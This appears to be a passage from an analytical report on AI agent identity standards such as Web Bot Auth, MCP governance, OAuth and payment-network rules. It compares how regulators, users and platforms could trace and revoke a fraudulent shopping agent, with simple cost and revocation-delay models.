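The eight companies are Amazon's AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's charter caps its top membership tier at eight, so a ninth company can't buy a seat. The next tier shares one board seat, and the lower tiers have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, including any increase in the cap.

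Within MCP, six core maintainers make the technical decisions, but the two lead maintainers have ultimate authority. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. Each of these people works for one of the eight companies.

Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could favour their employers' products or decline to add a security feature their employers dislike, though they don't accuse anyone of abusing this power. They also accept that a small group might improve security faster than a large committee. The IETF is also less open in practice than in principle. The most influential tenth of its contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of its drafts from 2010 to 2019.

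Unhappy developers could copy MCP's code and start a competing version. Bucknall and colleagues doubt this would work, because many potential backers already support MCP through the foundation. Their doubt seems justified. Better procedures wouldn't fully solve the problem either. The IETF's rules gave outsiders little say over Web Bot Auth in its first year of use, because Cloudflare didn't need the IETF's approval to deploy it.

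### Why it costs more to add security later

MCP's developers added OAuth in March 2025, when the protocol was already in use. Their first version relied on the automatic registration that can leave an agent's identifier untraceable. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study in which 96.6% of the tested MCP servers that use authorisation had a flaw in this kind of registration. In November 2025, the developers moved to a method in which the agent's software points to a description of itself at a web address. They kept the old method, with its weaknesses, as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

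A later problem was harder to fix. In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's official software can pass a command from a settings file to the operating system without checking it. One proposed fix, allowing the software to start only verified servers, would have broken every existing server started by such a command. Anthropic replied that MCP's design relies on the settings being trustworthy and that application developers must supply the safeguards.

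Such repairs can take a long time, as they have with the internet's older protocols. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to domain name records, dates from 2005 and still has single-digit adoption, partly because the first to adopt a security measure often gain little until others do too. Low adoption is a practical obstacle for Groundmark, one of the proposals that Domain Brief describes, which uses DNSSEC to protect agents' keys.

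Agent standards could repeat this pattern with delegation and revocation. If the winning format had no field to identify the AI travel agent that delegated a payment to a subagent, someone would have to persuade thousands of sites and operators to add one. Until they did, an investigator would have to work without that field.

### A small model of a website's choice

A simple model shows why sites might settle on one standard even if they have no strong preference. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that a site gains 1 unit for each percentage point of agent traffic it can recognise and pays 20 units for each standard it supports:

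net gain = percentage points recognised − 20 × number of standards

A standard that carries 15% of agent traffic is worth 15 − 20 = −5 to the site, so the site drops it. One that carries 60% is worth 60 − 20 = 40, so the site keeps it. Operators then have a reason to move their agents to the larger standard, which makes the smaller one even less attractive to sites. A slight lead can be enough to start this process, since a site would keep a standard with 21% of traffic and drop one with 19%.

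A shared proxy changes the result by spreading the cost. Suppose a company like Cloudflare pays 200 units to support each standard and divides the bill among 100 sites. Each site then pays 2 units per standard and gains 13 even from the smaller standard.

With a translating gateway, the site has to support only the larger format. Suppose that the gateway charges the site 3 units.

| What the site does | Traffic recognised | Cost | Net gain |
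|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the smaller standard | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| Supports the larger standard | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Supports both | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| Uses a proxy that supports both | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| Supports the larger and uses a gateway for the smaller | 75 | 23 | 52 |

The proxy could keep both standards in use, but its operator now decides whether it does. If the proxy supports only the larger standard, a site that wants the smaller one must take on the full 20 units and will probably give up. The gateway lets agents keep using the smaller standard, but it entrenches the larger one because the site receives only that format. The site also has to trust the gateway's translation, which may leave out details such as the delegation chain.

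The model assumes that agents carry only one credential and that every site values traffic equally. If 10 of the smaller standard's 15 points came from agents that also carried the larger one, supporting the smaller standard would add only 5 points. But a bank might gain 2 units per point because fraudulent agents could cost it so much. Without that overlap, the smaller standard would be worth 30 − 20 = 10 to the bank, so it could survive in banking after most other sites dropped it.

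An agent-identity standard could come to dominate through a proxy or browser, a payment rule or a government requirement. Several standards could also each dominate a different part of agent identification.

### A proxy or browser switches it on for everyone

Bundling has gone furthest so far. Rijo reports that in most deployments a proxy checks Web Bot Auth signatures for the sites behind it. A guesthouse that uses Cloudflare can therefore benefit from the protocol without choosing it, much as in the model. Browser warnings similarly helped spread web encryption, and existing accounts helped spread the large companies' login buttons.

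Google calls its use of Web Bot Auth experimental and signs only some requests, which weakens the case for an early victory. The working group is also chartered to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to examine the effects on the openness of the web, though it can't dictate a proxy's default settings. Even if every agent signed its requests, the contest would be only partly settled, since Meunier and Major don't define permissions, delegation or how a site comes to trust an agent.

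If Cloudflare stopped accepting older identification methods, an agent would need a signature to gain Verified status, and bundling would have become nearly a requirement. Google signing all of its agent's requests would be weaker evidence of the same change.

### Card networks make it a condition of payment

A payment rule helped HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's main protocol, get started. Bucknall and colleagues note that it was at first used mainly for financial transactions, where the card industry required it. Visa and Mastercard could also require agent signatures, and could make shops comply by shifting liability, as they did with chip cards. Both networks built on Web Bot Auth, the protocol Cloudflare already favours, so a rule from either would probably help it spread.

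Most of the web stayed unencrypted for about two decades, because a rule about card payments gave a news site or a library no reason to change. A payment rule for agents might likewise settle how they identify themselves at checkout, but not when they read, search or log in.

The clearest sign that one standard is coming to dominate would be a date after which shops must bear the loss on any disputed purchase made by an agent without an approved signature. Announcements of pilot purchases are much weaker evidence, since a network can arrange pilots with a few willing partners.

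### A government buys it or requires it

Bucknall and colleagues also partly credit the US government for the spread of HTTPS, because it required all federal websites to support the protocol by the end of 2016. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, expects that NIST's work on agents may influence purchasing requirements and the supervision of financial institutions. A bank whose supervisor required certain credentials would then demand the same ones from its suppliers.

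But HTTPS had no serious rival by 2016, so the government was speeding up adoption of a standard that websites had already chosen. When governments backed OSI against a protocol already in use, they failed. NIST's project would also begin with organisations' own agents, so it is more likely to strengthen OAuth and SPIFFE inside companies than to determine what public websites accept. Federal agencies lack a common identity system for their own agents, PYMNTS reports.

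A purchasing rule that named one credential format would be strong evidence that this route was working, especially if agencies couldn't satisfy it by buying products that support several formats. A rule that only required "strong agent identity" would leave the choice of format to suppliers. The ITU and Chinese standards would matter more if a large country required companies to follow one of them to do business there.

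### Different standards win different parts of the job

There may be no single winner. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent standards form a "layered stack" in which protocols such as MCP and A2A do different jobs. Seven of the paper's eight authors work for Microsoft, which has one of the eight top seats at the foundation that looks after both protocols, but others see a similar pattern. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than people might expect.

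The way the IETF groups divide the work supports this view. DAWN would help software find an agent, Web Bot Auth would identify the service sending a request, and OAuth would carry the user's permission. Some of these parts are also starting to fit together. Web Bot Auth now lets an operator publish its keys through the same kind of web document that MCP adopted for registration, so one file could serve both.

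This arrangement wouldn't necessarily spread power. Rivals still compete within a layer, as with the many proposals for listing agents in the domain name system, and one company can be strong in several layers. Cloudflare helped write Web Bot Auth, checks the protocol's signatures for a large part of the web and has a seat on the board of MCP's foundation. Neither Web Bot Auth's working group nor DAWN is working on how a site should decide which agents deserve trust, and private lists such as Cloudflare's and Visa's already serve that purpose.

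If agent-identity standards become established as separate layers, a hotel's records for one booking should contain a Web Bot Auth signature, an OAuth token and a payment mandate, each from a different issuer. But if one company usually issues all three, it will have much of the power that a single winning standard would have given it.

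## Who could trace and revoke an agent under each design

A hypothetical fraud makes the designs easier to compare. The operator is a three-person company whose shopping agent has a few thousand customers. It rents the AI model from a large lab and runs the agent in a cloud browser, a web browser on another company's servers. One customer gives the agent stolen card numbers and has it order phones from 200 shops for delivery to parcel lockers. The other customers are honest, and the operator doesn't know about the fraud.

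Some records exist whichever design the shops use. The lab and the browser company each have an account for the operator, probably with billing details. There may also be a record of what the agent did, since AWS's *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser* describes activity logs and session replays in Amazon's cloud browser. The operator has an account for the customer, and each shop has an order with a card number and a locker address. The designs differ in how quickly someone can trace a suspicious order to these records and in who can then act.

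### A private directory of signed agents

With a list like Cloudflare's, a shop can see that orders came through the browser company but may not see which operator sent them. Singh (2026), in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, notes that when a hosting platform holds the signing keys, the platform is the accountable party that a site sees. Amazon's browser currently works this way. According to AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* (2025), Amazon plans to switch to separate keys for each customer, and until then shops cannot single out one customer's agents to let them in, cap their requests or forbid them to open accounts.

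A shop or regulator would have to ask the browser company who the operator is, then ask the operator who the user is. Any shop can block the browser company's signature, and Cloudflare can remove the company from the list that many sites rely on. Either step would also shut out other operators who rent the same browser. The browser company can cut off just one operator by closing its account, which stops the agent at all 200 shops until the operator finds another host. The operator can close a single customer's account without affecting its other customers.

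Singh proposes that each operator have a separate web address within a shared directory and keep its own private key. A shop could then block one operator, and an honest operator could change hosts without losing its reputation. Singh says the main burden is automating domain records and certificates, which is routine for a large host. Singh runs such a directory and so has a stake in the idea, but it would fix a real problem.

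An appeal would go to the company that made the decision. At Cloudflare, the small operator may not be able to appeal, because the entry on the list belongs to the browser company.

### Open credentials

If the operator has its own credential, the shop doesn't need to ask the browser company for a name. A vLEI would identify a registered company, while an ANS name would identify only a domain. The delegated token might also refer to the user, perhaps by an account number that only the operator can match to a person.

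Each shop can refuse the agent, and the operator can cancel the customer's tokens. The issuer can withdraw the operator's credential, but that would harm thousands of honest customers. It would also have no effect at shops that accept another issuer, so nobody can stop the agent everywhere by withdrawing a credential.

An operator that loses its credential could appeal to the issuer or try a different one. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) reviewed five protocols, including MCP, A2A and ERC-8004. None fully defined how to admit and remove participants, and none defined when a decision must go to a human. The review was about groups of agents that make decisions together, but the operator would run into the same gaps, so its right to a hearing would have to come from a contract or a law.

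### A payment scheme

A card network can identify the operator if the agent is in its registry. Identifying the user is harder if the card is stolen, because the bank that issued it knows only the victim. Verifiable Intent would make the bank confirm the user's link to the card, which might have prevented the fraud. But the user could avoid this check by having the agent type the card numbers into each shop's ordinary checkout form.

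A bank can decline an agent's further charges at any shop within seconds, but only on its own cards. The network can remove the agent from its registry, but this stops the agent only at shops that check the registry. Victims and shops can use the dispute process, but the operator has no comparable right to challenge the agent's removal.

### A public register

A public register of agents is still a proposal. If one existed and the agent carried its identifier, a regulator could look up the operator on the first day and use a court order to get the user's name. Removing the operator from the register would stop the agent only at shops that check it, unless the law required large platforms to refuse the agent, as US phone carriers must refuse companies that the FCC removes. The operator could probably appeal to a court, which makes this the strongest of the five designs on appeals.

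Regulators might not be ready to use such a register well. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) find in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that financial regulators and the firms they supervise have no shared vocabulary for describing an agent's risks. In April 2026, US bank regulators also left agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk management. A regulator might therefore quickly learn who runs an agent but struggle to judge whether the operator controlled it properly.

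### Anonymous credentials

With anonymous credentials, a Moderator can stop renewing the customer's Credential after a few bad payments, but nobody can use that Credential to find the customer or the operator. The fraud could end quickly if all 200 shops share a Moderator. If each shop has its own, the customer can start again at every shop, but needs 200 Endorsements because each one works only once under PACT's scheme.

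The shops still have the card numbers and locker addresses, so the police can investigate as they would any other card fraud. If a Moderator wrongly cuts off a customer, the customer still can't get a proper review.

### Who holds which powers

The table sorts the answers by who holds the power to trace or revoke an agent. "Users" means the people who use the agent, and "platform owners" includes the browser company, Cloudflare, the card networks and Moderators.

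| Design | Regulators | Users | Platform owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private directory | Must ask the browser company for the operator's name and the operator for the user's; can't block the agent themselves | Can cancel through the operator's app; may lose access because of someone else's fraud; have no appeal of their own | The browser company can name the operator and stop its agent; Cloudflare can block the whole browser service and handles complaints |
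| Open credentials | Can read a domain or company name from the credential; must ask the operator for the user's name | Can cancel their own tokens; must take complaints to the operator or issuer | Can each refuse the agent on the sites they protect; can't withdraw its credential unless they issued it |
| Payment scheme | Can ask the network for the operator's name and the operator for the user's | Can block their own cards and dispute charges | The network can name the operator, remove its agent and decide payment disputes; banks can stop the cards |
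| Public register | Can name the operator and strike it off; need a legal order for the user's name; courts hear appeals | Can complain to a public body | Can refuse struck-off agents, and may have to if the law says so |
| Anonymous credentials | Can't name anyone from the credential; must start from the order | Keep their names out of the credential; can't get their record reviewed | A Moderator can cut off a user at the sites it serves; can't name the user or operator |

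In the first four designs, the operator is usually the only party that can match the agent's activity to a user. An honest operator will help, but if the operator is part of the fraud, the best lead may be the payment details it gave to the browser company or the lab. Those two companies can also stop the agent at every shop without harming other operators, though none of the five designs requires them to.

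### What an agent can do before it loses access

The delay before a revocation takes effect matters more for agents than for people because agents work so fast. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives a simple formula for the worst case:

requests let through = requests per second × seconds until the revocation takes effect

The table applies it to an agent that makes 10 requests a second. The rate is illustrative, as is the last column, which assumes 50 requests per order.

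| How revocation works | Longest delay | Requests let through | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers store the key directory for 24 hours | 86,400 seconds | 864,000 | 17,280 |
| Checkers store the key directory for five minutes | 300 seconds | 3,000 | 60 |
| The agent's token lasts five minutes | 300 seconds | 3,000 | 60 |
| A gateway asks for revocations every five seconds | 5.2 seconds | 52 | 1 |
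| The agent's token allows 50 uses | Depends on the agent's speed | 50 | 1 |

The 24-hour figure matches the sample directory in Meunier and Major's draft of Web Bot Auth. It is a worst case, and if the operator removed the key at a random moment, the average number of requests would be half as large. Taking the whole directory offline wouldn't help, because Meunier and Major tell checkers to keep their stored copy when they can't reach the directory. Otherwise, an ordinary outage would revoke every key in it.

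The long delay matters most when a thief uses a stolen key at shops that don't know about the theft, since shops that know about it can block the directory's address at once. Singh advises against day-long storage for shared directories and uses five minutes.

The 5.2-second delay comes from *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), which tested a gateway between agents and cloud systems. The gateway's checks and logging together added about 28 milliseconds to each action in one test environment and 137 in another. When the gateway lost contact with the revocation service, it refused every request once its stored information expired. This is safe, but an outage of the revocation service would also stop legitimate agents.

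Limiting the number of times a token can be used caps an agent's requests however fast it works, because a faster agent runs out of uses sooner. Parakhin, who works for the login company Okta, simulated an agent making 100 requests per unit of time. A token that lasted 60 units let through 6,000 unauthorised requests, while one that allowed 50 uses let through 50. The limit applies to each token separately, so ten subagents with 50 uses each could still make 500 requests.

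Short-lived tokens also slow honest agents down. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), each renewal takes time, and being able to revoke any branch of a delegation chain adds a delay that grows with the chain's length.

### A delivered notice is not a completed revocation

All these figures assume that the revocation reaches the software that enforces it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They set up eight gateways that allowed or blocked agents' requests. Two receivers accepted revocation notices, and each passed them to four of the gateways. The notices used CAEP, the protocol that supporters of open credentials want services to use for this purpose.

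The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each notice, so the sender had no sign of a problem. But 112 of the 225 test requests went through, and each one created a file or a database record. This happened in all 30 rounds, and in all 30 rounds of a repeat on separate machines. No requests got through when the notices reached every gateway, or after the researchers restored the connection.

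The researchers assigned exactly 112 of the requests to the four cut-off gateways, so the 49.78% figure doesn't measure how often revocations fail in practice. More importantly, a sender who sees only the acknowledgement can't tell a successful revocation from a failed one.

Liu and colleagues also tried this with a live agent that worked on files and databases and could change its plans after each reply. When revocation worked, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's further requests. When it failed, all 344 further requests went through, resulting in 145 changes. The agent used an older, smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, on only ten tasks, so the numbers could differ a lot for current agents.

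In the phone fraud, the operator could send a cancellation to all 200 shops, receive an acknowledgement from each and still not know whether the orders had stopped. Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only after every listed gateway confirms that it is enforcing the change and a separate check finds no further effects during a set period. A regulator who orders a revocation should ask for the same evidence, although it would not cover gateways missing from the list.

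Revoking a token may also fail to stop work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a job started with a token may never check again whether the token is valid. If the agent had scheduled phone orders for midnight, cancelling its token at noon might not stop them.

### Agents that identity standards can't reach

An agent can avoid all of this by not identifying itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT agent signed its requests. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that they disclosed by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers and used home or local internet addresses. Rijo reports that other companies have since started signing, but signing remains voluntary. In Amazon's cloud browser, the operator can leave signing off, according to AWS's *BrowserSigningConfigInput*.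 A shop can't turn away all unsigned visitors, because they include nearly all its human customers.

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no lab or browser company has an account to close. Stolen keys are worse in one respect, because they lead investigators to an innocent operator. An operator with a bad record can also start again at a new address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since their protocol is for honest clients.

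Identity standards can therefore help most with operators that have something to lose. They can help when a reputable company's agent overspends or floods a site by mistake, or when a customer misuses an honest service, as in the phone fraud. They can also help show who should pay for irreversible damage, such as a leak of private data. They can do little about a determined criminal who runs an agent privately and doesn't need a good reputation.

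For those cases, a site needs limits that work on any visitor. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer before important actions, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. A phone shop could hold any large first order to a parcel locker, whether it came from a person or an agent, until the shop had checked the payment, though this would delay honest customers too.

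### Changes that would shift power, and what they would cost

Public logs would make it harder for a directory's owner to abuse its position. Singh wants shared directories to log every key they add or remove. If the log also recorded the reasons for removals, outsiders could see whether a platform treated its competitors more harshly. But a public log can reveal a directory's customers. Singh suggests letting some operators use pseudonyms, but admits this leaves a conflict between privacy and accountability.

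Logging whether each revocation worked would also take computing time. Liu and colleagues' test system needed 3.8 seconds to store confirmations from 1,024 gateways. At that speed, it would not keep up with more than about 950 revocations an hour, although saving the confirmations in batches should help.

A duty to answer lawful trace requests would help regulators most if it covered browser companies and labs, which may be able to name an operator even when its agent carries no identifier. Those covered would have to keep records that they might otherwise delete and pay staff to check that each request was lawful, which would be hardest on small hosts. The duty would also add to the privacy risk that Flanagan describes, because the records would cover honest people too. Court approval and short retention periods would reduce that risk, but short retention would leave investigators without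 records for some older cases.

An off switch that the user controls would take power from the operator. The user would cancel the agent's authority through a service they choose, and shops would check with that service before accepting an order. The Lisbon traveller could then stop the payment subagent without waiting for either company. The checks would slow purchases, and the service could learn where the agent shops. If the service went offline, shops would have to choose between refusing authorized agents and accepting cancelled ones. The switch would not stop the phone fraud, because the fraudster would control it.

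Notice and appeal before delisting would protect operators from a platform's mistakes. Cloudflare's published policy for Verified bots describes neither. But a fraudulent agent making 10 requests a second could make another 864,000 during a day's notice, so a platform should be able to suspend an agent immediately when it has evidence of fraud, and hear the appeal afterwards. It could give advance notice in less urgent cases, such as when a crawler visits a site slightly too often.

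The platform would have to pay people to hear appeals, and explaining its suspensions could teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. A mistaken suspension would still harm an honest operator, even one that won its appeal. A three-person company might not survive a month without its agent, so the platform would need to decide appeals within a few days.
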